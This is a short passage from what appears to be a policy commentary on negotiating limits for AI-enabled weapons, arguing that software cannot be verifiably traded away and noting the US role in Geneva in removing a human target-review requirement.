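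A government can't trade away software as it can missiles, which can be destroyed. A navy that agreed to restore human approval would keep the code, the test results and the officers who knew how to use them. Building the weapons before negotiating also takes years, during which the rival may build its own and come to depend on them.

The United States already has enough to bargain with, including the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot and a growing fleet of drones. Those weapons helped give it strong influence in Geneva, which it used in September to help remove the requirement that people review targets chosen by AI.
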